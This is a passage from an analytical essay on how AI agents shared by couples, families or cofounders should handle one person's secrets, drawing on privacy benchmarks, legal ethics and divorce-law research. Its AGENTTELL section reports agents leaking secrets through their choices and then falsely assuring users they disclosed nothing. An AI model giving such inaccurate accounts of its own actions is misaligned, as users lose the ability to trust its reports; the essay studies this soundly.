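The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from 2004, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information, so no fact is private or public in itself. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that define a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Ana's agent can properly tell the lawyer's receptionist about her appointment, but telling Ben the same fact would betray her. The agent can still tell Ben that she is "busy from three to four", because that is a different kind of information from "seeing a lawyer".

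The theory works best where norms already exist, as they do between patients and doctors. Couples have had little time to develop norms about what one partner's assistant may tell the other partner.

In communication scholar Sandra Petronio's theory, people regard private information as their property, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner. Co-owners have to agree on how much to pass on, who else may know, and who decides. When one of them breaks the rules, it causes what Petronio calls "boundary turbulence", and people change their rules to regain control.

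This fits couples well, because much of what an agent learns from one partner belongs to both. If Ben once told Ana about a breakdown he had at university, and Ana mentions it to her assistant while asking how to support him, she has made the assistant a third co-owner of that information without asking Ben. Information about their mortgage arrears belongs to both of them from the start. Information about the appointment with the lawyer belongs to Ana, although the marriage it concerns is also Ben's. Petronio's theory explains why Ben would be angry that Ana mentioned his breakdown, but it doesn't settle which co-owner should prevail when they disagree.

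Zhang and colleagues surveyed 412 users of smart-home assistants in China. People's sense of risk rose sharply when data left the home network, and again when the provider passed it to other companies. Promises to anonymise the data did little to reassure them about this sharing. These worries are reasonable, but the survey covered only companies, and the person Ana most wants to keep the appointment from lives with her and shares her home network.

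### What Ben learns from a refusal

Suppose Ben asks an agent that works for both of them whether Ana is seeing a divorce lawyer. He thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she is. If she is, the agent always declines to answer. If she isn't, it usually says so, but out of general caution it declines 10 percent of the time. When it declines, Ben's estimate should become

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.05}{0.145} \approx 0.34$$

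By most tests the agent has kept the secret, yet Ben now thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his suspicion is right. If he asks again next week and the agent makes a new decision about whether to answer, a second refusal raises his estimate to about 84 percent.

If the agent declined equally often whether or not Ana had something to hide, Ben would learn nothing from a refusal, and his estimate would stay at 5 percent. Even to keep his estimate below 10 percent after one question, the agent would have to decline at least 47 percent of the time when Ana has nothing to hide.

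If the agent always answered "no" to protect Ana, Ben could never rely on a "no", even when it was true and Ana badly wanted him to believe it. The agent would also be lying to Ben, whom it also serves, whenever the true answer was "yes".

So the agent needs to adopt a rule about topics before there is any secret to protect. It could tell both of them on the first day that it never reports what either of them asks in private, and then give Ben that answer whether he asks about lawyers or birthday presents. But then it can't reassure Ben when he has nothing to worry about, which is much more likely. Testers who mark every unnecessary refusal as a mistake would also mark this agent down for being consistent, even though its consistency protects Ana.

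### Leaks in a shared office system

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests how information spreads when several people use the same system of agents. Its benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning work or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which people may know it. For example, a scheduler needs to know that someone is unavailable at ten, but not that they have a medical appointment. Every task can be solved correctly without revealing anything inappropriate, and none of the users is trying to pry.

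The researchers ran eight models in three arrangements, with instructions to put privacy first. These are the averages across the models.

| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts passed on | Necessary facts gathered | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | 36.8% | 96% | 72% |
| One agent per person, linked by a coordinator | 26.4% | 70% | 49% |
| One agent per person, in direct contact | 19.0% | 57% | 53% |

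Giving each person a separate agent cut leaks by up to half, largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task required. Newer models also leaked. When one agent served everyone, Claude Fable 5.1 completed the most tasks, at 83.3 percent, but revealed 40.3 percent of the facts it should have withheld. GPT-6 Astra revealed 19.3 percent, the lowest rate in that arrangement.

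In absolute terms, these rates overstate what a colleague would end up reading. Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if it came out in any of three attempts. They also looked at the information the agents collected and exchanged, which a final answer might have left out.

How often the agent leaked a private fact depended on how the fact related to the task. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, personal facts that had no bearing on the task leaked 0.2 percent of the time, private details attached to a useful fact 35.7 percent, and facts that merely seemed relevant 42.9 percent. An agent arranging dinner probably wouldn't reveal Ana's medical history, but it might well say that she can't do Thursday because she is at the lawyer's.

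In a household, a divorce affects decisions about the lease, the savings and next summer's holiday, so an agent has a plausible reason to mention it almost every day, whereas a colleague's divorce is irrelevant to most decisions in an office. The norms are also vaguer at home. Even in workplaces, where people had job titles, human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels about who may know what in 80.6 percent of cases.

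### Asking about someone who is in the room

Al-Ratrout and colleagues used simulated rooms to test whether an agent knows who is speaking to it, and also how it answers one person's questions about another. Each of the two people in a room had a profile of eight facts, only four of which came up in the conversation. At some point one person asked the agent about the other, for example what she liked to do in her free time. There were 120 such questions.

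Qwen 3.6, a small model, included something the other person had never said aloud in 3.3 percent of its answers when it had only the questioner's profile, and in 45.3 percent when it had both profiles. For Mistral Small 3.2, the figure rose from 1.4 to 25.9 percent. The extra information also made the agents more useful, since the share of Qwen's answers that included a correct fact about the right person rose from 14.5 to 56.2 percent. The agents had no instructions about privacy. Most of the facts they revealed were harmless, such as long hours on a farm or an interest in television.

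The researchers then gave Qwen two versions of a privacy rule.

| Instruction to Qwen | Revealed an unspoken fact when asked about one | Answered when the fact was already public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what people have said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential, so say you don't know | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict rule made the agent nearly useless for talking about the other person. If Ben had told Ana at breakfast that he was free on Saturday, the agent might refuse to remind her at lunch. The rule also required the agent to say it didn't know, which would be untrue if the answer was in the profile. Larger models would probably separate public from private facts better, but they would need a record of what each person has said in front of the other, and most assistants don't keep one.

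### An agent that gives the secret away by what it picks

Agents can also leak personal details through their choices, without saying or writing anything. *AGENTTELL* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of consecutive errands on different websites. In one pair, the user began by asking the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The agent then read a trade union's membership list to find the user's role, and afterwards signed the user up for a community event. It could complete the registration either through the union or without naming an organisation.

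The agent picked the option that matched the user's secret in 61.1 percent of 7,630 such sessions. When the secret was union membership or a similar affiliation, agents that had read the record picked the matching option in 90.3 percent of sessions. Agents that skipped the first errand, and so knew no secret, chose the neutral option 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.2 percent for agents that knew one.

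An observer can infer a lot from such a choice. Agents picked a given revealing option 61.1 percent of the time when it matched the user's secret and 1.2 percent of the time when the user had a different secret. On those averages, someone who thought a particular secret had a 5 percent chance of being true would raise that to about 73 percent after seeing the agent pick the matching option, compared with the 34 percent that Ben reached after a refusal.

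Reminding the agents didn't solve the problem. In 18.1 percent of the sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it must not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7 percent of those sessions. In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. One agent opened the help page for Premium subscribers and then said it had used the name of the plan only internally. If Ana asks her agent whether it has told Ben anything, a sincere-sounding "no" is weak evidence, and she would do better to check what the agent did.

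Agents were more likely to leak facts they had worked with. In scenarios that allowed the comparison, having a secret made the agent 71 percentage points more likely to pick the matching option if the first errand required that secret, and 32 points more likely if it didn't. The main reason seems to be note-taking, since agents wrote the secret down in 93.3 percent of sessions where they needed it and 25.5 percent where they didn't. Once they had written it down, they leaked it at about the same rate whether or not they had needed it. An agent that had helped Ana prepare questions for her lawyer would probably be more dangerous than one that had only seen the entry in her calendar.

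The observer in these tests was a simple website that saw one choice. Ben has lived with Ana for years, so he can infer more from each choice, and he may see dozens of them. But the six-month lease might simply be cheaper, and Ben could wrongly conclude from it that Ana is leaving.

### When Ben opens the laptop

In October, Haupt reported in *The New Relationship Minefield* (2026) that people were finding painful secrets in their partners' AI chats. In December, the Russian news site Lenta.ru retold a Reddit user's story that he had read his wife's ChatGPT conversations and learned she had stayed married to him because she couldn't afford to divorce him. Nobody has verified the story, and no study appears to have measured how often partners read each other's AI chats.

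An agent can behave perfectly and still be the source of this kind of leak. Ana's chat history may hold more than she would have written unprompted in a diary, because the assistant asks follow-up questions. The assistant's memory summary also makes Ben's search quicker, because he can read one page instead of two years of conversations.

The transcript is also weaker evidence of Ana's views than it appears. She typed some of it on the worst nights of the year, and some of the harshest wording may have come from the assistant.

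Separate logins, a lock on the device, and conversations that the software doesn't save are effective practical protections. The agent can help by leaving the appointment out of its summary and the lawyer's name out of notifications on a shared tablet. When Ana first raises something this sensitive, the agent should also tell her where the conversation will be stored and who else uses the account.

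### Separate memories, filters and permission

If an agent keeps a separate memory for each person, it has nothing about the lawyer to reveal when it works for Ben. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps some lessons for one user and shares others with everyone. The system splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part, and a separate process writes up each part. Notes from the protected part can go only into that user's memory, so the system doesn't rely on a model to label its own notes correctly.

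The researchers planted private facts, such as a half-finished loan application, in the files of simulated users doing software and office tasks. At most 0.02 percent of their checks found a planted fact where another user could read it. Ordinary preferences leaked more often. In the main versions of the system, 0.9 to 4.8 percent of checks found one user's preference in another's memory. These preferences were about things like date formats, but in a household a preference can be a secret. If Ben learns through his agent that Ana has started to prefer one-bedroom flats, he can guess that she is thinking of leaving, even if he never hears about the lawyer.

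The result is encouraging for facts that belong to one person, such as a password. It is less encouraging for couples, because the system has to decide whose memory to store a fact in, and a note that "they have been arguing about money since March" concerns both partners.

Adding a shared memory can undo much of the benefit of separate ones. When Gupta and colleagues gave each agent both a private memory and access to a shared one, the agents found more of the facts they needed and leaked less in messages, because they sent fewer of them. But the share of facts that reached someone who shouldn't have had them rose from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent, depending on the privacy instructions, because the agents put private facts in the shared memory, where everyone could read them.

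A filter that checks what an agent is about to pass on works better than instructions, but the agent gathers fewer of the facts it needs. In the same benchmark, the filter with the smaller loss of the two tested reduced inappropriate facts from 24.8 percent to about 6 percent. The share of needed facts the agent gathered fell from 97 percent to 77.9 percent.

In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) interviewed 13 parents and their children aged 13 to 15 in the United States, then spent two hours with each pair designing imaginary household agents. The families wanted several agents with familiar roles, including a household manager, a tutor and a family therapist. They didn't want what one agent learned to pass automatically to the others, even if one company ran them all. One father reasoned that the therapist knowing something didn't entitle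 everyone else to know it.

The researchers derived four design principles from these sessions: each agent should keep its own memory, ask in conversation before sharing, share only selected items, and manage over time what it remembers. The study is only a rough guide to what Ana and Ben would want, because it was about keeping teenagers safe, and the families were few, mostly well educated, and had no working system to try. Still, asking at the moment of sharing suits a couple better than a page of settings, because Ana can quickly answer a question like "Shall I tell Ben why you're busy on Thursday, or just that you are?"

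Even if the agent tells Ben about Ana's private conversations only when she agrees, a refusal can still reveal something. If she isn't seeing a lawyer, she will usually let the agent say so. If she agrees nine times out of ten, a refusal again raises Ben's estimate of the chance that she is seeing one from 5 percent to 34. Economists call this unravelling, where people with nothing to hide speak up and everyone else's silence becomes suspicious. For a few subjects, such as lawyers, doctors and calls to a helpline, the agent should therefore decline to answer even when the person concerned would allow it. Ana can still tell Ben herself.

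### What lawyers and therapists do with one spouse's secret

Human professionals who serve two people at once have faced this problem for decades, and they have not settled on one answer.

Many lawyers who act for a couple, for example on their wills, use a no-secrets agreement. Both spouses accept at the start that the lawyer may tell each of them anything relevant the other reveals. In the commentary on its model rules, the American Bar Association advises lawyers to explain this in advance and to warn that they will have to withdraw if one client insists on keeping something important from the other.

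Family therapists start from the opposite default. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's code of ethics forbids a therapist to reveal one person's confidences to others in the same treatment without that person's written permission. If Ana told a couples therapist about the lawyer in a private session, the therapist couldn't mention it in a joint session unless she agreed in writing. Some therapists find this so awkward that they ask clients to give written permission before treatment begins by signing a no-secrets policy.

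In *A. v. B.* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court decided what a law firm could tell one client about another when nobody had agreed on clear terms. The firm had prepared wills for a husband and wife who left their property to each other. It then took on a woman with a paternity claim against the husband, having missed the conflict because of a clerical error over his name. The firm wanted to tell the wife that her husband had a child she didn't know about, since part of her estate could eventually pass to that child. The husband sued to prevent it. The court allowed the firm to tell her that the child existed, but not who the child or the mother was.

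The Florida Bar's Opinion 95-4, from 1997, dealt with a husband who told the couple's lawyer that another firm had drawn up a change to his will that left money to a woman he was having an affair with. The ethics committee concluded that the lawyer could not tell the wife and had to stop acting for both spouses.

The New Jersey and Florida answers are opposite partly because the circumstances were different. New Jersey's rules gave lawyers an unusually broad power to disclose information to remedy a client's fraud, and the court decided that the husband's silence counted as fraud. The New Jersey couple had also signed a letter acknowledging that information from one could become available to the other, although it didn't explicitly say that the firm would share everything. The New Jersey firm had learned about the child from the child's mother, while the Florida lawyer heard the secret from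 the client himself.

The Florida answer also has a weakness, which is that refusing to explain can itself reveal information. If a lawyer abruptly stops acting for a couple and can't say why, the wife can tell that the lawyer is withholding something. The committee accepted that the withdrawal would almost certainly make her suspicious. If lawyers withdrew only in such cases, she could work out most of what was being withheld.

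The no-secrets agreement is the better default for a shared agent, within the decisions it handles for both people. Before Ana or Ben types anything, the agent should tell them both that what either says to it about the move may reach the other. If Ana then begins "don't tell Ben, but", the agent can interrupt before she reveals the secret, which a human lawyer rarely manages to do. The rule doesn't suit a mediator agent, which, like a family therapist, needs each person's permission before it passes on what they said in private. An agent that advocates for Ana doesn't have to tell Ben what she says, but it may not lie to him.

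A no-secrets agreement is safe only if each person can also talk to someone else in private. A person who is afraid of their partner needs to be able to ask about leaving without the partner finding out, and they can't do that if the household's only agent has to share everything.

An agent shared by cofounders can be more open. Each founder usually has a right to see the company's records, so an agent that runs the company's accounts should hide nothing in them from either founder. One founder's talks with another employer are a harder case, because they are personal but could ruin the business. When siblings care for their father, the most sensitive information is often his. If he tells one daughter about a diagnosis and she tells the family's shared agent, he should decide whether her brother is told, as long as he is able to.

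### Parents and teenagers

Between adults, what an agent may reveal can depend largely on what each person has given it permission to share. But a 14-year-old's parents have legal duties towards the child that partners don't have towards each other, so an agent may sometimes have to tell the parents something without the child's consent.

OpenAI's rules matter most in practice because American children mention ChatGPT far more often than any other chatbot. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026) that it would automatically move users to a teenage version if they gave their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimated that they were under 18. Alerts to parents are separate and require the parent and teenager to link their accounts.

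A parent whose ChatGPT account is linked to a teenager's can receive an alert about possible self-harm or an eating disorder, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). Parents cannot read the conversations. When the controls first came out, trained staff reviewed possible cases of self-harm before anyone contacted the parent, according to Parameter's *OpenAI introduces parental controls to support teen safety in ChatGPT*. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that parents can manage settings such as whether ChatGPT saves memories about the teenager. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent when they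 do.

In October, testers found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents often didn't arrive. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes more than 4,000 test prompts, sent before and after the August launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, and gets some of its funding from the AI industry. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert came. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts.

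A system that waits for a pattern will send fewer false alarms, and a tester's new account may not resemble a real teenager's, but a teenager in danger may also open a new account that same night. The institute worries that the product will give parents false confidence, and a hypothetical example shows how it could. Suppose 100 of 10,000 linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given month. If the system catches 80 percent of them, a teenager whose parents get no alert has about a 0.2 percent chance of being in danger. If it catches only 10 percent, the chance is about 0.9 percent, barely below the original 1 percent, so the parents learn almost nothing from the lack of an alert.

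Making alerts more sensitive can also produce more false ones. If the system that catches 80 percent also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 teenagers, it sends 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Many parents would accept that ratio when the danger is suicide, since a parent, unlike a chatbot, can lock away pills or drive to a hospital. But each false alert exposes a private conversation, and the teenager may then stop confiding in the chatbot or anyone else.

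Some teenagers confide in AI because it isn't a parent. A 13-year-old boy in the study by Wen and colleagues valued AI because it "won't judge me", though he also thought using a chatbot as a "talking buddy" was a stupid idea. Several of the children wanted to talk a problem through with an agent first and then raise it with their parents in their own way. Parents welcomed this as long as they heard about serious risks, and both parents and children wanted to have the important conversations with each other.

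The researchers' proposed therapist agent follows that order. Parents set the criteria for disclosure in advance. When a conversation meets them, the agent tells the teenager so, helps them prepare, and supports them in telling their parents themselves. It contacts the parents directly only if the danger is immediate, and it keeps the teenager informed. Nobody has tested this with a working agent, but it deals with the strongest objection to alerts, that they go behind the teenager's back. Much still depends on the criteria. One family wanted to know if a child used a parent's shopping account to buy beer. If alerts covered matters like that, teenagers would soon learn to hide everything from the agent.

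Danger to life is a much better threshold for an alert, provided the teenager knows about it before they start talking. The alert also has to go to somebody safe. If a girl tells the agent that she wants to die because of what her father does to her, an alert to her father could put her in more danger. The family should choose another adult for the agent to alert when they link the accounts, while everyone is calm.

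## When an agent should stop acting for both people

An agent that has helped Ana and Ben compare rents for months can suddenly become the wrong adviser for both of them if one starts to think about leaving. Lawyers have long had rules about when to refuse to act for two people at once and when to stop.

### How lawyers decide

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if acting for one client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that duties to somebody else will materially limit what the lawyer can do for a client. The lawyer may still act if no law forbids the arrangement, neither client is bringing a claim against the other in the same proceeding, each client gives informed consent that is confirmed in writing, and the lawyer reasonably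 believes that each will get competent and diligent help.

According to the comments in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Conflict of Interest* (1985), one state's version of the rule, a lawyer who sets up a joint venture for several people can't argue for every position each of them might take, because the lawyer also owes loyalty to the others. But the mere possibility of trouble doesn't require disclosure and consent. The lawyer has to judge how likely the clients' interests are to diverge, and whether that would distort the advice or rule out options a client should hear about.

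In practice, an agent can apply this test by asking whether there is advice it would give Ana if it served only her but can't give while it also serves Ben. This kind of conflict may well exist if Ana asks whether to keep her savings in her own name, but a disagreement about a holiday doesn't create one.

Missouri's comments allow one lawyer to act for people whose interests are generally aligned despite some differences, but not if their interests are fundamentally antagonistic. The lawyer should consider whether the clients are already hostile to each other, whether they expect a lawsuit or a contentious negotiation, and whether the work will create a relationship or end one. By these standards, Ana and Ben can share an agent to choose a flat, but not to argue over who keeps it after they separate. A mediator agent could still help them divide it.

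Consent counts only if the clients know how the arrangement could hurt them and what alternatives they have. A client's advance consent to any future conflict is ordinarily ineffective, because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. Ticking a box while setting up a household assistant is this kind of consent. The agent should therefore ask again when the task changes, for example when a couple who wanted help comparing rents ask it to draft a loan agreement between them.

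### Leaving, and what happens to the files

If a conflict appears partway through, the lawyer ordinarily has to withdraw unless the clients give informed consent to continue. Either client can revoke consent or dismiss the lawyer at any time. Usually the lawyer has to stop acting for everyone, not only the client who objected. A lawyer who kept representing Ben would be advising him against Ana while knowing what Ana had said.

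A lawyer must keep protecting a former client's confidences. But the Supreme Court of Missouri requires lawyers to warn joint clients that, if they sue each other, attorney-client privilege will probably not protect what they told their shared lawyer. Ana and Ben should be at least as careful with a shared agent, since a court could order either of them to hand over the chats.

According to the comments on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.7, a lawyer's failed joint representation can bring extra cost, embarrassment and recrimination. An AI agent is cheap to replace, but it may be paying the rent and holding the only list of the children's appointments, so stopping everything at once could do more harm than the conflict. The agent should stop advising on the disputed matter, keep doing the routine tasks both people have approved, and give each of them a copy of the joint records.

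### When the company is the client

Cofounders, unlike a couple, can have someone represent their company, because the law treats it as a separate person. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Organization as client*, a version of the ABA's Rule 1.13, a lawyer hired by a company represents the company, and the directors, officers and shareholders it acts through don't become the lawyer's clients. When the company's interests conflict with a founder's, the lawyer should tell the founder about the conflict, that the lawyer can't represent them, and that they may want their own lawyer. The founder also needs to understand that conversations with the company's lawyer may not be privileged.

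Founders can easily misunderstand whom the lawyer represents. They chose the lawyer, tell the lawyer what the company wants, and may have talked for hours about their own shares. Business Law Today's *Who Is the Client?* adds that the company may not exist yet when the work begins. The lawyer and founders can agree that the future company will be the client, but the founders might not understand that arrangement or never form the company. An ABA ethics opinion from January 2025 advises lawyers to explain their role to people in an organisation "early and often", according to the ABA Journal's *Employees, shareholders and others can get confused about an organization counsel's client*.

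Founders can easily mistake a company's AI agent for a personal one. It answers each of them in the same friendly tone at any hour, and the chat window looks the same whether they ask about payroll or about quitting. A notice in the settings won't be enough, so when a founder starts asking about their own salary, shares or departure, the agent should tell them that it works for the company.

### Could the family be the client?

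Shaffer (1987), in *The Legal Ethics of Radical Individualism*, argued that lawyers should sometimes see a family in the same way. He discusses a teaching case in which a middle-aged couple, John and Mary, want wills before a trip abroad. Following John's instructions, the lawyer drafts matching wills that leave everything to the surviving spouse and then to the children. After John signs, the lawyer asks to speak to Mary alone, and she says that several provisions are not what she wants. She would change them if John never found out, but not if it meant a confrontation with him.

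One commentator on the case thought the lawyer's mistake was to talk to Mary alone. Another would have let the lawyer draw up a different will for her, provided that John learned it existed, though not what was in it. Shaffer rejected both commentators' assumption that the lawyer had two separate individuals as clients. He thought John and Mary's promises to each other came out of their family, not the other way around. In his view, treating them as strangers who happen to agree misdescribes them and encourages the lawyer to withdraw at the first sign of trouble instead of working to keep them together.

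This is partly right. Mary's dilemma exists because she cares about the marriage as well as the money, and sending her to a separate lawyer might start a fight that neither spouse wanted. *The Morality of Choice* also describes this as a real risk of having separate lawyers, but it considers the risks of sharing one serious too.

Cahn and Tuttle's *Dependency and Delegation* gives the main reason to be wary of treating a couple as a single client. It says a strong idea of marital unity was more plausible when the family invariably spoke "through the husband's voice alone". Unlike a company, which has directors and votes to establish what it wants, a marriage has only the spouses. If one spouse keeps quiet, the family appears to want what the other wants, and nobody records that the quiet one has lost anything. An agent that serves "the household" would likewise mistake one person's wishes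 for the family's whenever that person did most of the typing.

*Love Among the Ruins* (1998) observes that when families fall out, people often repudiate sacrifices they made for the family and seek compensation, sometimes from the adviser who let them make those sacrifices. The agent can reasonably keep the family in mind and look for an answer both people can accept, but it shouldn't treat the family as a principal whose interests can override Mary's.

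Cahn and Tuttle are also doubtful about one lawyer acting separately for each spouse and keeping each one's secrets. Even the lawyer would find it hard to describe the conflicts that might arise, so the spouses can rarely give informed consent. Two people who confide separately in the same household assistant have roughly this arrangement. It would be less of a problem for an assistant with a truly separate memory for each person than for a lawyer, who can't forget what one spouse said before talking to the other.

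### When one partner controls the other

Mary might be giving way because she loves John or because she is afraid of him. Coercive control is a pattern in which one person dominates another through threats, isolation, surveillance or control of money, with or without physical violence. Suppose Dan controls his partner Clara in this way. An agent could help him control her while following any of the arrangements discussed so far.

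Suppose Clara and Dan's shared agent uses Nash's rule to divide 100 points of wellbeing between them, and any split is possible. The rule gives each person their fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the 100 points. Dan can therefore gain by making Clara's fallback worse.

| What Dan does | Dan's fallback | Clara's fallback | Dan gets | Clara gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
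| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Takes her bank card | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Also threatens to hurt her if she leaves | 30 | −20 | 75 | 25 |

Each point Dan takes from Clara's fallback moves half a point from her to him. The total is 100 in every row, so an agent that monitored only joint welfare would miss this shift. Adding up scores doesn't reward the threats directly, but it relies on Clara's answers. If she is afraid, she may report that she is happy with whatever Dan prefers, and that answer looks the same as a high caring weight.

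Neutrality can help a controlling partner. Suppose Clara wants to visit her sister every week and Dan wants her never to go. A mediator agent that treated these as two ordinary preferences might suggest every other week. Dan would get half of what he had no right to demand, and the agreement would imply that Clara needs his permission to see her family.

If Dan is controlling his partner, a shared account lets him see her calendar, purchases and perhaps her location. Even a sensible rule such as "neither of us spends over £500 alone" could stop her from paying a deposit on a flat. An advocate agent that gets information only from Dan may accept his claim that she is secretive and can't handle money, and help him write the messages he uses to control her.

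Family mediators screen for abuse by interviewing each person alone before agreeing to mediate. One widely used American questionnaire, the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns, covers specific things a partner may have done, such as choking the person, following them or controlling their money. People who wouldn't describe themselves as abused may still report these acts. Under an earlier version of the family mediation standards, from 2000, mediators were supposed to keep watching for abuse throughout the mediation. If they found it, they were to consider separate sessions, a supporter in the room, a referral to local services, or ending the mediation safely.

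An agent can ask the same questions, but it can't tell who is holding the phone, whereas the lawyer in Shaffer's case knew that John had gone to another office. If Dan is sitting beside Clara, or typing as her, a "no" to every question would be worthless, and if she answers truthfully on a shared account, he might read it that night. The agent should give everybody the same information about private help at the start, so that nobody can infer anything from it. It shouldn't ask for details until the person has a channel that their partner can't open, and even then it should give a "no" little weight.

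No published study appears to have tested whether an assistant shared by a couple can recognise when one partner controls the other. The 2026 office tests of shared agents are a poor substitute, because a controlling partner can question the assistant every day for months. CoupleWork's message screening is more relevant, but its accuracy is unknown.

### Does being able to leave change how people are treated?

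Changes in American divorce law provide some evidence. In 1969 California passed a law letting one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, and many states followed. Before such reforms, a spouse who couldn't prove fault or get the other's agreement could move out, but couldn't take a share of the couple's assets or remarry. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers used the different dates of the reforms to estimate their effects, comparing 36 states and the District of Columbia, which changed their laws, with 14 states that had changed earlier or not at all.

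In the reforming states, domestic violence by both men and women fell by about 30 percent between surveys in 1976 and 1985. Women's suicides fell by 8 to 16 percent, and the number of women killed by their partners fell by 10 percent. The reforms had no discernible effect on men's suicides or on the number of men killed by their wives.

Extra divorces can't easily account for the fall in violence. More than 10 percent of couples had reported some violence, so a fall of about a third amounts to more than three couples in every hundred. But the married share of the population fell by only 1 to 2 percent in the decade after reform. Even if every extra divorce had ended a violent marriage, much of the decline would remain unexplained. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that violence also fell in marriages that continued, probably because it is harder to mistreat a spouse who can leave.

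The evidence has two weaknesses. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that killings of women by their partners may already have been falling in the reforming states. Their statistical method can also give biased answers when states change their laws at different times, which is why *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime* (Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham, 2022) returned to the question. The method partly compares late reformers with early ones, which misleads if the early reforms are still taking effect. That may be the case here, because Stevenson and Wolfers found that women's suicides kept falling for more than a decade.

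Other studies disagree about whether such reforms increase or reduce violence. Dee (2003) found that the American reforms had little effect on violence against wives but led to more killings of husbands, while Corradini (2023) found that a similar reform reduced domestic violence in Egypt (both summarised by Shourian and Ghosh). In *Don't Leave Me Alone*, Calabresi (2024) found that physical violence between partners in Mexico rose by 7.2 percent five to nine years after the law changed, with no significant effect earlier or later. One possible reason is that some controlling people become more violent when they fear losing their partner.

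So the right to leave seems to change how people behave inside a marriage, but it doesn't reliably make them safer. The main lesson for an agent is that its permissions should let each person leave without the other's approval. If Clara needs Dan's approval to leave the shared account, copy her own documents or spend her own wages, the software has restored something like the old consent rule. The agent also shouldn't automatically notify the other person when someone leaves, because the weeks around a separation can be especially dangerous.

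### People who can't give instructions

Leaving doesn't protect someone who can't instruct an agent. Suppose an 82-year-old father has dementia. His daughter wants him to stay at home, while his son wants to move him into a care home and sell the house. The siblings share an agent that manages their father's care, and they expect to inherit equally.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes a procedure for building AI for operators with a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care to someone who depends on them. The designer has to establish whose interests the system serves, and whether some people take priority, before deciding how to combine those interests. If the designer lists only the son and daughter, the agent could find a perfect compromise between them and still neglect the father.

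The father should therefore come first. One way to write this is

$$\max_a\; w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) \quad \text{subject to } U_F(a) \ge m$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are how well an arrangement serves the two children, $U_F$ is how well it serves their father, and $m$ is the least that is acceptable for him. A stricter version would always choose whatever was best for him and consider the children only to break ties. But then a slight improvement for him could justify wrecking his daughter's health, which he might never have wanted.

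The children shouldn't set $m$ alone, because a low value saves them money or effort. The agent should work from what he said when he was well, what he says now, and the decisions of whoever holds legal authority for him. He may be unable to judge a house sale and still know that he wants to keep his dog. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as specific to each decision, so a failed memory test isn't a reason for the agent to stop listening to him. If the son holds the power of attorney and asks the agent to move money to himself, the agent should refuse and suggest that the family get independent advice.

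Benthall and Shekman's duty of impartiality applies between the children. In the law of trusts, a fiduciary can treat people unequally under this duty, but neither self-interest nor favouritism may influence how it balances their interests, and it should look to the purpose of the arrangement. Here that purpose is the father's care, so the agent could ask more of the son because he lives five minutes away, but it couldn't favour the daughter for paying for the subscription. The company behind the agent also has an interest, because if it sells one household plan, it loses something whenever its agent advises people to get separate help.

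Young children need similar basic protection. Parents usually decide for them, but two parents can agree on something that suits both adults and harms the child, such as asking a six-year-old to carry messages between their homes. The agent should decline that part of the plan and keep helping with the rest. If separating parents ask it to question the child about which parent to live with, it should stop acting for both of them. A child who knows that both parents will read the answer can't answer freely, and courts can appoint someone independent to ask.

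Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already covers agents who serve more than one person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt (2025) describes in *Governing AI Agents* as the field's most authoritative text, requires someone who acts for both sides of a transaction to deal fairly with each and tell each about the other. The agent must also disclose facts that would reasonably affect either side's judgement, unless that side already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Kolt doubts, however, that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest will work on software. A lawyer who ignores a conflict of interest can lose fees or a licence, but an AI agent has neither, and its user may be unable to follow its decisions. The limits on serving two people therefore have to be built into the product, and someone other than its users needs to test them.

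### A couple planning a budget

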